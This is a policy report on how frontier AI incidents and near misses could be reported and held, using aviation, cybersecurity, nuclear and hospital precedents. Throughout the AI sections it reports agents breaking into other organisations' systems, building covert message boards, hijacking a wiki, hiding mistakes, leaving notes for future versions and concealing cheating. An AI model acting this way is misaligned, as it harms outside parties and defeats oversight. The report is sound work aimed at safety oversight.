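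Counts of collision-avoidance alarms understated the risk at Reagan National. An airliner's collision-avoidance system first warns of nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, orders the pilot to climb or descend. It does not issue these orders below 900 feet on descent, and aircraft landing on runway 33 crossed the helicopter route below that height. Reagan National had 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and ranked 114th of 257 airports, so anyone using this measure would have looked at other airports first. ASIAS had identified some risk a few miles from the airport, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record the milder warnings that continued at lower altitudes.

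The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to nearly all of the data but did not recognise the risk. Its automated system flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed these mainly to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and did not normally search for voluntary reports of the same events. They classified none of the encounters as a near midair collision. In 2022 the FAA introduced a method for analysing such encounters together, but withdrew it for revision after three months. When the NTSB finished its report, the FAA had no date for introducing the method nationally.

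Hindsight makes the warnings look more obvious than they were. The 85 pilot reports about helicopters were among 16,116 that concerned the airport, and the 90 mandatory reports were among more than 172,000. But controllers in the airport's tower had found the hazard before the accident. After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, they formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. Their superiors did not adopt the idea and, members recalled, gave little explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used the term "hotspots" for places on the ground.

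Some staff had also learned not to report problems. Employees told investigators that managers discouraged certain reports because they made the facility "look bad", according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say*. One safety specialist, who would speak to the NTSB only after retiring, described events that should have led to mandatory reports but did not. Other controllers said they were comfortable using the voluntary system, and they had filed 520 reports through it. Staff reluctance to report probably hid some events, but it cannot explain the failure to act on those that were reported.

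Confidentiality also did harm, although it was not the main cause. ASIAS protects the airlines' and controllers' reports so closely that even the NTSB received only de-identified summaries of them. An outsider who suspected a problem before the crash could have searched the public ASRS database, but it held only about one relevant report a year.

In its probable cause finding, the NTSB blamed the FAA for placing the route so close to a runway approach, for not regularly reviewing routes and the available data, and for not acting on recommendations. The FAA's administrator largely accepted the point about data, describing the problem in *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator* as "a failure to translate that data into action". The agency has since analysed airports across the country, though it could have done much of that analysis before the crash. In March 2026 it told controllers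 to stop relying on pilots to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart by sight in busy airspace.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published their own review, *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*, at Congress's request in November 2026. It faulted the FAA for correcting breaches of procedure without asking what made them likely, and for not checking whether its corrections reduced the risk. The review also found that the Army's risk assessment before the flight did not list collision with a civilian aircraft as a hazard. Some of the dangers remain nearly two years after the flight.

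The comparison with TWA 514 is discouraging. In 1974 nobody had the job of putting the warnings together. By 2025 several organisations did, with far more data, and the people closest to the hazard had proposed a remedy. But they lacked the authority to carry it out, and the officials who had that authority did not have to give them a reasoned answer.

### A sharing programme that lost two thirds of its members

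Other schemes fail earlier because people stop contributing. In 2016 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service through which companies and government bodies exchange technical signs of cyberattacks. This is information sharing, not incident reporting, but it also depends on voluntary contributions.

Its membership peaked at 304 in 2020 and had fallen to 105 by 2024, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. Most of those who left were outside the federal government, where membership fell from 252 to 87. The auditors attributed much of the decline to weak efforts to recruit and keep members. The service cost about $1 million a month to run.

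The volume of material followed a different pattern, falling from about 12 million indicators in 2020 to 810,000 in 2022, then rising to 10.3 million in 2024. The low point came after a single federal body, which had been contributing about 9 million, stopped taking part. The recovery came mainly from one cybersecurity company that joined in March 2024 and supplied 89 per cent of the indicators in the collection open to all members. The 2024 total is therefore a poor guide to whether the programme was healthy again.

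The quality of the information did not necessarily improve as the volume grew. An earlier audit, DHS OIG (2022), found limited progress on quality in 2019 and 2020, when membership was still growing. The members whom the auditors interviewed for the later report called the service useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants they approached replied. Voluntary reporting has the same problem with low participation.

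A frontier AI scheme with six members would depend more on any single member than CISA's does. One developer could supply most of the reports because it was careless, ran more tests or was unusually honest, and if it left, the others could receive very few.

### What an AI scheme would have to measure

The evidence supports expecting people to report more when they trust the recipient, as they did when NASA replaced the FAA in that role, and expecting their reports to uncover hazards that others can fix. It is plausible that reporting reduces accidents, especially when those hazards are repaired, but no study described here isolates the effect. Frontier AI could produce better evidence than aviation or medicine has, because its agents leave detailed logs. This would require measurement to begin before a scheme receives its first report, since a baseline taken a year later would already reflect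 changes in both how willing people are to report and how much danger there is.

Measuring whether confidential reporting prevents accidents would first require a fixed definition of what counts as a near miss. The NTSB asked the FAA for an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of such encounters. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* reports that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy complained in February 2026 that the FAA still had not produced a simple definition of a close call. The federal definition of a control near miss is a start, but the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" could lead two developers to count the same event differently. A custodian could give both developers the same sample logs and measure how often they agree.

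Each developer would also have to record how many runs its agents made, how long the runs lasted and what access the agents had. It would need to record changes in monitoring too, since a better monitor will find more incidents even if the models behave as before.

An independent review of logs, chosen at random by someone other than the developer, would be the equivalent of the hospital studies. Suppose reviewers find 50 near misses in the sample and the developer had reported 10 of them. Its capture rate is 20 per cent, and the custodian can then judge whether a rise in reports the next year reflects more candour. Serious incidents may be too rare for this method. Anthropic's first review found three break-ins in about 141,000 test runs, and at that rate a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. Reviewers would need to measure the capture rate on near misses and search separately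 for the worst cases. They would also need access to logs that developers have good reasons to keep confidential.

The custodian should measure what happens after a report just as carefully. It should know how long it took to warn other developers, how many of them checked their own systems, what they found, and whether a later test showed that the repair worked. It should also record which recommendations a developer refused and why. There is a precedent in aviation, where the FAA must answer the NTSB's recommendations and the NTSB publicly grades the answers. In September 2026 the NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses on the Washington collision unacceptable, according to Airways Magazine's *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*. The NTSB could not compel the FAA to act, but everyone could see where the FAA had not, an advantage the tower controllers'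 working group never had.

The most informative figure would be how often the same failure recurs. After a warning about OpenAI's message board, for example, a custodian could have counted how many developers later had the same trouble and checked whether they had acted on the warning. With so few developers, that count would not prove much statistically, but it would be a better measure of safety than the number of reports.

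## What reporting channels do frontier AI developers have today?

As of December 2026, a frontier AI developer can report a near miss to its main competitors under a private agreement, report it to two federal agencies, or publish its own account. Developers have no equivalent of NASA, which collects aviation safety reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). An industry coalition has drafted a scheme based on ASRS, and a White House task force is designing a reporting process, but neither appears to be taking reports yet. Some states and the European Union also have mandatory reporting rules. No single channel combines a neutral custodian, legal protection and public lessons.

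OpenAI's message board, which its staff noticed in late May 2026, is a good case to test the channels on.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum has piloted the agreement among its six member companies, each of which gives and receives information. Sharing information with competitors can breach antitrust law and expose trade secrets, so the Forum set up legal and technical safeguards against both.

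Whatever a member shares must fall into one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) or poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to steal or manipulate models, including who is behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

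A member may use what it learns for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, it may improve its monitoring, test its own models for the same weakness, or generate training data that closes a known safety gap. These limits are meant to address the fear that a report will help a competitor build a better product. They are probably hard to enforce, because an engineer who has read how a rival trains its agents can't forget it when working on something else.

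In May 2026 the Forum called the first year's results promising, saying that shared information had led to concrete improvements at member firms and helped develop resources against misuse. But it gave no examples and no count of reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether all six companies contribute or one or two submit most of the reports. It also has not published figures that would show whether warnings are useful, such as how many members checked their systems after receiving one.

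The agreement was already in force when OpenAI's staff saw the message board. Since it covers model autonomy, OpenAI could arguably have warned the other five companies in May. Anthropic began its review of old test runs only after OpenAI's public announcement in July, which suggests that Anthropic either received no warning through the Forum or did not act on one. A sharing agreement also can't help when a member's leaders have not recognised a problem, as was the case at OpenAI.

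What Forum members learn from one another currently stays largely among them, but the Forum plans to admit other developers and to explore sharing information with governments.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would take reports from many more organisations. Developers, companies that deploy agents, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and independent researchers could all join. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft proposal for comment on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat as contributors to the draft and cites ASRS as a precedent.

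According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report any case in which an AI system gets into another organisation's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses and preserve the evidence, including prompts, agent logs and the credentials involved.

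SAFE's rule would require a developer to report an incident regardless of intent, even if it happened because the model believed its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic would have had to report its four break-ins, although it had told Claude that there was no internet access. The rule also seems broader than the federal definition of a control incident, which leaves out an agent that follows an attacker's instructions. If such an agent broke into another company's computers, a SAFE member would apparently have to report the break-in.

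Members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of data. They would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days and provide an update on repairs within 90.

OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence on 20 July. Counting from that day, OpenAI would have had to report to SAFE by 24 July and publish an account by 19 August. It announced the break-in on 21 July, so SAFE would have done little to speed up the public announcement. SAFE could have made more difference with the message board, because it would have received a report by early June if the near-miss rule covered it.

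SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. It might also publish reusable tests and detection rules. These could be more useful than a written lesson, because a developer could run them on its own systems to check for the same problem.

The drafters want SAFE to be neutral, with no single vendor or industry segment controlling its findings. In principle, a company could not veto SAFE's conclusions about its own incident. But the company would write the 30-day account itself, and the deadline is subject to security, legal and investigative constraints, so a company that wanted to delay could probably find a constraint that applied.

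Comparing SAFE with aviation can be misleading. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that SAFE was modelled on ASRS and likened an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and has access to everything it does, to a flight recorder. But flight recorders are used mainly to investigate accidents, which ASRS leaves to the NTSB. SAFE would handle both accidents and near misses. It would also require its members to report, whereas pilots report to ASRS voluntarily, and it would expect a company to publish an account of its own failure.

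SAFE also would not offer anything like the FAA's waiver of penalties, as the draft contains no formal safe harbour for a company that discloses damaging details. The alliance is relying on security teams' custom of sharing threat intelligence. Julien Soriano, also of Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback. The custom may not carry over to SAFE, because a company that shares threat intelligence is usually describing what an attacker did to it or its customers, while a SAFE report would often describe what the company's own agent did to somebody else.

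Government agencies could join the exchange only as observers, with no control over it. That should reassure developers who don't want a regulator to run it, though how much would depend largely on which reports the observers could see.

The larger problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when it published the draft. The draft gave no launch date or way to file reports, and SAFE does not appear to have launched since. It could still be useful without the two companies, since its other members also run agents and a report is harder to trace to one of 120 organisations than to one of six. But it would miss many incidents that occur while developers test unreleased models.

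Outside specialists have welcomed the idea. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. Krell points out that when an agent tries to cross a boundary and fails, nobody publishes it. Existing systems for reporting software flaws don't fit such cases well, because there may be no faulty code to patch.

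### The federal agencies' voluntary route

The guidance that the three federal agencies published on 16 October also created a way to report to the government. The guidance consists of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents, and the last three concern reporting. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, so the official terms are "SI control incident" and "SI control near-miss".

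NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) distinguishes control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. The AI system in a control incident may not compromise a computer at all. It might instead make an unauthorised payment, contact outsiders or move machinery.

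Any organisation can report a cyber incident through CISA's existing portal. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* describes questions the agency added on 9 November about malware, hacking techniques, insider threats and an adversary's tactics. Hugging Face could have answered most of these questions in July, but they would have suited the case of OpenAI's message board much less well because there was no human attacker.

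Under the new practices, a developer first notifies anyone whose systems its agent compromised, including organisations the agent only passed through on the way to its target, and gives their responders timelines and transcripts. It also makes any legally required reports. It can then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to two specialist centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA. According to National Law Review, these reports should focus on what the agent did without instruction and why.

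The agencies have not settled how serious an event must be for a developer to report it. A control incident must involve "significant" actions, but the agencies leave severity scores to future work and tell each organisation to set its own criteria. Because so many questionable episodes are under review, the choice of criteria could change the number of reports the agencies receive by orders of magnitude.

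Legal protection is also limited. According to National Law Review, the document does not address privilege, the rule that keeps some material out of court, and companies should consider having lawyers direct their investigations. That might protect a developer, but it would also give lawyers more say over what a report contains. National Law Review also predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably. Ignoring the voluntary guidance could therefore hurt a developer in court, but so could following it, because the developer's records of what went wrong might be used as evidence.

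Under the practices, the company decides what to publish. A developer could have told NIST and the NSA about a message board in May, but its competitors would have heard about it only if the developer or one of the agencies told them.

MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST also wants to set up a group in which organisations exchange lessons from AI incidents, but neither plan has a deadline.

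The Secure AI Act, introduced by Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis in 2024, would have created a more ambitious federal hub, with a public database of voluntary reports about AI security and safety incidents. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The October practices came from the executive branch, as a step towards carrying out a recommendation in the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan.

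### The White House demand for disclosure

A week before the agencies published their voluntary practices, the White House told AI companies that they had to report incidents. The demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had announced on 4 October. On 9 October Anthropic told the task force's leaders about incidents it had discovered in late September, including the visa applications. The task force responded that companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement, in which the leaders call the process "not optional". They did not explain how they would enforce it or what the penalties would be.

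"Immediately" is also ambiguous, because it could mean immediately after an incident or immediately after the developer discovers it. One of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. According to Hoefer, the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew what had happened. A rule requiring immediate notice after discovery would therefore have shortened the delay by a couple of weeks at most, while better monitoring could have shortened it much more.

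At its first official meeting on 15 October, the task force agreed to develop ways for developers to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is in charge of building the system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at the same meeting and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. That puts its deadline in February 2027.

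It is still unclear whether the new process will be mandatory. Participants in the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Two days later the task force's head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. By mid-November the administration had not announced a reporting requirement, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

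Developers also don't know how the government would use their reports. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court, helps lead the task force. Scott Kupor, another of the task force's leaders, has suggested that officials should be able to check outside auditors' findings and pursue enforcement, MeriTalk reports. A developer that reported a failure could be giving evidence to people with the power to act on it. Pilots had the same fear when the FAA ran its own reporting scheme in 1975.

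In November the task force discussed legal protection, but accounts of the meeting differ on whom it wants to protect. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that agencies should limit liability for the next 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays that account. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* instead describes relief for companies whose defences AI overwhelms. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* similarly refers to critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies.

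If the relief covers only the victims of attacks, it might help a company in Hugging Face's position, but it would not protect OpenAI if it reported that its agents were responsible. If Bloomberg's account is right, OpenAI might benefit too. In either case, the task force was asking agencies to hold back, which would not stop a victim from suing.

Michael told the November meeting that he was making progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. On 3 December, officials met six of the companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists milestones that include an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of December, and a meeting of an independent board committee by the end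 of January. These could help companies find incidents sooner, but none establishes a way to report them.

### What the developers publish themselves

OpenAI set up its own reporting procedure after a dispute over an episode it had not disclosed. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki site in the spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It promised to write criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach.

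On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for cases of misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. According to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, any employee can flag a possible case. Safety and alignment teams then investigate it and decide whether it warrants public disclosure. OpenAI designed the process so that it could publish quickly, even before it could fully explain the behaviour. A separate category covers complex investigations that involve other organisations, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have belonged there.

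The first six reports came out on the same day. They described models that hid mistakes from users, left instructions for future versions of themselves, uploaded files to the internet so that they could cite them, and passed messages through software repositories or websites. In one case, an OpenAI model in training received unauthorised instructions from an unreleased OpenAI model to ignore the company's rules and conceal its own cheating.

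The message board would fit among these. Under the framework, the staff who saw it in May could have flagged it to an investigating team, which might have prevented the confusion in July. The framework is also the only channel described here designed to take reports from a developer's own employees. Its weakness is that OpenAI still decides what to make public. The company acknowledged that the six reports did not cover every case it knew about and were not representative of the most serious ones, and it warned against using them to judge how often models misbehave.

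Other developers have also published further reports, though they have not always described a standing procedure. Anthropic followed its July report with another on 9 October, which covered the false police tip and several other unintended actions. Leaving out a name gives little protection when someone else who knows what happened is free to disclose it. The October report did not go into detail about the other government agencies affected, but a State Department official described the visa applications to Curi and colleagues the same day.

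These publications don't follow a common format, so readers can't easily compare companies. OpenAI hopes its framework will lead to shared standards for which cases developers should disclose and what their reports should contain.

### Reports from researchers and users

Some incidents come to light only because outsiders notice them. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, after others had reported it publicly. An outsider who has evidence of an incident may not know whom to tell.

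Even experienced researchers often can't find the right channel for reporting a flaw in an AI system, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. A developer may have several inboxes for different types of report, and organisations vary in what information they ask for and what rules they have about sharing it. Reporting a flaw to one developer does nothing to speed up a report to another, even if both companies' models have it. Many researchers give up and post jailbreaks on social media, where attackers can read them too. The article is by the builders of FLARE-AI, a flaw-reporting tool meant to help with these problems.

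A tool of this kind avoids one of the main difficulties of confidential reporting, since a researcher who reports a flaw in somebody else's model is not admitting fault. But outsiders can report only what they can see. They might have noticed the hijacked wiki, though they could not see the message board inside OpenAI's server.

On 28 October, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a voluntary pilot in which countries would exchange reports of serious failures and near misses experienced by governments, businesses and other users of AI. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), Wong argued that developers' reports may miss what happens to their customers. Participants would first agree on categories and on what to record, then look for secure ways to exchange the reports.

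Thousands of organisations may use the same model, so a custodian could publish a hospital's report without making the hospital easy to identify. If the report named the model, readers could still identify the developer. Wong made the proposal at a meeting hosted by Finland and Norway. The hosts said experts from interested countries would continue the discussion, but they gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

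### No channel does the whole job

SAFE's design comes closest to combining the three features. It would have independent governance and publish lessons that other organisations could test, but it offers no legal protection, and the two developers with the best-known incidents did not belong to the alliance behind it. The Frontier Model Forum includes those developers, but it is their own industry body, and the public sees almost nothing of what they share. The federal practices let developers report to someone outside the industry, but don't settle what happens if a court or another agency asks for the report. The White House could add legal protection, but its task force would be an unusual choice of neutral custodian because one of its leaders is an enforcement chief.

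Employees also lack a routine way to report incidents outside the company. An engineer at OpenAI who saw another message board could flag it to the safety teams. The company would then decide whether to warn the Forum's other members, notify NIST and the NSA, or publish a report. Whistleblower laws may help an engineer who believes the employer is hiding something serious, but they are a poor substitute for a system like NASA's, which lets pilots send ordinary, low-stakes reports without asking their airline.

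| Channel | Who reports | What | To whom, and by when | Protection | What comes out | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern | One another, continuously | Limits on use; safeguards for trade secrets and antitrust compliance | Private warnings; general statements about results | Operating; signed in March 2025 |
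| SAFE | Member organisations, including researchers | Unauthorised access, data breaches, continued probing, certain near misses | SAFE, within four business days | Confidential first report; no legal safe harbour | Companies' accounts within 30 days; shared tests and guidance | Draft |
| Federal practices | Organisations that train or test agents | Control incidents and near misses | NIST and the NSA, after any mandatory reports | Privilege not addressed | Details that companies publish, as early as feasible | Available since October 2026; voluntary |
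| White House task force | All AI companies | Incidents involving their models | The government and those affected, "immediately" | Liability relief under discussion; scope unclear | Disclosure to the public expected; process undecided | Demand made; process unfinished |
| OpenAI's framework | Employees | Misaligned behaviour | OpenAI's safety and alignment teams | OpenAI decides what to publish | Public reports on selected cases | Operating since September 2026 |
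| FLARE-AI | Outside researchers | Flaws in AI systems | Developers and other recipients | Depends on each recipient's rules | Depends on the recipients | Built |
| Singapore's pilot | Governments, businesses and other users | Serious failures and near misses | Participating countries; timing undecided | Respect for security and commercial sensitivities | Undecided | Proposed |

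## Who should hold the reports, and how should they be guarded?

A custodian of AI incident reports would hold material that competitors, attackers and plaintiffs would like to read. Developers will be candid only if they trust the custodian with it, while the public needs some assurance that the custodian isn't just helping developers hide it. Organisations that satisfy developers tend to worry the public, and vice versa.

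Kolt and colleagues say that a government body receiving developers' reports needs the capacity to protect sensitive information, the expertise to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. Legal authority can discourage reporting, since pilots would not report to the FAA, which could punish them, but did report to NASA, which could not. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that different agencies might receive different kinds of information, which may resolve this problem. One body can collect and study reports while another enforces the law, so long as they don't share the reports.

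### Four kinds of custodian

| Custodian | Trust of reporters | Independence from them | Technical skill | Security | Legal standing | Public legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Low if it can punish them | High on paper; close ties can weaken it | Competes with industry for staff | Experience with secrets, but large old systems | Strong powers; disclosure laws apply too | High |
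| Public body without enforcement powers | High if enforcers stay out | High | Good if it does research in the field | Similar to a regulator's | Official, but exposed to changes of policy | High |
| Industry-funded body | High among members | Low | High, since members lend staff | Depends on budget; staff may have ties to rivals | Mostly contracts | Low unless outsiders share control |
| Independent non-profit | Has to be earned | High if no few members pay for it | Varies | Depends on budget | Contracts, unless a law recognises it | Moderate |

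Besides the risk of punishment, giving reports to a regulator is a problem when they criticise its own decisions. The FAA had approved the helicopter route involved in the Potomac collision, so a report about the route was also a complaint about the FAA. Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports that Michael Graham, a member of the accident investigation board, said he was amazed at how much data the FAA's air traffic organisation had and how little it seemed to do with it.

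Government ownership does not guarantee security either. MeriTalk's *FAA Falls Short on Securing 45 Critical Systems, OIG Says* reports that auditors found the FAA had not fully implemented 1,836 of the 16,245 security controls required on its 45 most critical systems, or 11.3 per cent. Those systems run air traffic, and an archive of reports would be much smaller and easier to protect, but it would also offer attackers a more concentrated store of valuable information.

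Industry bodies and non-profits usually have no official powers, so they have to use contracts, pressure or something members want to keep them taking part. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have each tried this with organisations filing the reports.

### How airlines pool their data

The FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), the national pool of airline safety data, in 2007. MITRE, rather than the FAA, holds the airlines' confidential data. MITRE is a non-profit that runs a research centre for the FAA.

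Every member signs an agreement with MITRE on how it will collect, store, use and share the data. Airlines remove the names of crews and of the company before they submit anything, according to *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. A board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions must then approve each analysis, so MITRE can't examine an airline's record on its own initiative or just because the FAA tells it to.

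The board answers to no higher body. It relies on its members to hold one another to account, according to the Joint Planning and Development Office's *Phase 2 Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing Concept of Operations* (2009). Under that plan, members keep control of their own data and can grant access to it one study at a time, and everyone may use the shared data only to improve safety. ASIAS's *About* credits this limit on use with establishing trust.

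Airlines can't use the system to compare themselves with a named rival. MITRE's portal shows an airline its own data beside an aggregate for similar airlines, so it can learn that its unstable landings are more frequent than average without learning whose are less frequent. This removes an obvious reason not to join, since no competitor can turn the figures into an advertisement. (MITRE must still be able to tell whose data is whose, or the portal could not work. The scheme is confidential, not anonymous.)

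The terms attracted nearly the whole industry. ASIAS grew from 11 airlines in 2007 to 44 in 2013, and by September 2020 its 41 airlines accounted for 99 per cent of air carrier operations by the FAA's count, according to an audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General.

But in 2013 only about 70 FAA accounts could open the confidential side of the system, and most airline inspectors never saw anything from it. In the auditors' survey of inspectors and analysts, 74 per cent of those who knew of ASIAS thought that national trends from the confidential data would improve their oversight. The FAA had promised to pass on such trends by December 2010, then moved the date to December 2015. The Washington Times (2013) reported that H. Clayton Foushee, a senior FAA official, defended the secrecy as necessary to get airlines to hand over information.

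How much the arrangement improved safety is uncertain. Foushee credited ASIAS with helping officials adopt 16 major safety initiatives. The auditors counted 76 safety measures from the government and industry team that uses ASIAS findings, and traced only five to the confidential data. The counts of 16 and five probably use different definitions, but even 16 is modest for a system that by then had more than 136,000 crew reports and data from nine million flights. The later audit found that the FAA still had no robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis.

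A group of AI developers could copy the agreements and the limits on use almost word for word, but the board would need more thought. An airline executive who approves a study of data from 44 airlines learns very little about any of them. If six AI developers each had a seat on the board, five directors would be rivals of the company that filed a report, and they might be able to identify that company from a request to study "agents that built a message board in a software server". The board should therefore approve kinds of analysis in advance and leave individual cases to the staff.

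### Peer pressure in nuclear power

American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. They fund it, and every operator of a US nuclear power station belongs to it. Teams of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities visit each station about every two years and grade how well it runs. INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and operating mistakes and sends the lessons to its members.

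INPO shares its grades with the chief executives of the other utilities but doesn't publish them. A badly run station therefore embarrasses a utility in front of its peers, but not in public. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums, so leaving INPO would be expensive.

The Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania offers evidence both for and against this model. INPO had criticised the station in private for years. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The following January INPO wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top two executives soon left. Few regulators could have achieved that with a letter. But INPO's private criticism had not fixed the station before the regulator stepped in, and people who lived nearby had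 no way of knowing about the criticism.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded in 1989 after Chernobyl, extended the idea to other countries. Its members also review one another's stations and keep the results confidential. But they work under many governments and share no regulator or insurer, so WANO has much less power to press a poor performer to improve. The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi station was a member before the 2011 accident, and WANO expanded its reviews afterwards.

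Frontier developers share one of the conditions that made INPO work. Nuclear utilities feared that one more serious accident anywhere could close all their reactors, and a disaster at one AI company could similarly bring restrictions on the rest. But the utilities mostly sold power in separate territories, so they risked little by letting each other's engineers inspect their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and similar inspections would show their test systems to the people best able to copy them. There is also no insurer that all of them need. Grading developers would suit an inspection body better than a custodian of voluntary reports, because a company that expects a grade has a reason to leave things out of its reports.

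### Patient safety organisations

Congress took a different approach for hospitals in 2005, when it created a legal category, the patient safety organisation. These organisations collect reports of errors from hospitals and other providers, look for patterns and send back advice. They may be non-profits, companies or parts of larger bodies such as hospital associations. The federal health department lists organisations that certify they meet its conditions. Reports sent to listed organisations have special protection in court.

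The conditions deal mainly with conflicts of interest. A patient safety organisation must serve more than one provider and disclose its financial and other ties to those it serves. If it belongs to a larger body, it must keep the reports separate from that body. Health insurers can't run one. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses protected reports, including staff, can be fined.

Hospitals choose which organisation holds their reports and can change it, which encourages good service but scatters the reports among dozens of archives. A national database receives de-identified data from some of them. AI has too few reporting companies for such a market. If six developers divided themselves among three custodians, each custodian would see reports from two companies, and nobody would notice that the same failure had happened once in each pair. Official recognition seems worth borrowing.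 A government sets and publishes conditions for a private custodian and can remove one that breaks them, without holding the reports itself.

### What METR was allowed to see at OpenAI

OpenAI has provided one detailed example of a frontier AI company opening sensitive incident records to outsiders. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it brought in two staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found and the terms on which they worked.

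The researchers reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days at its offices over three visits. The agreement listed seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and why. OpenAI added one of them and chose the dates to be covered, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly everything the researchers read came from the last week of that period. The message boards that agents had used since May were out of scope, as were the failure of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

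Within those limits, the researchers had generous access. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI attested that it had redacted nothing from the transcripts, though most seemed to be missing a small part of the agent's activity and some ended early. The researchers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for further data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Nor could they run the unreleased model behind most of the attack; OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to that model too.

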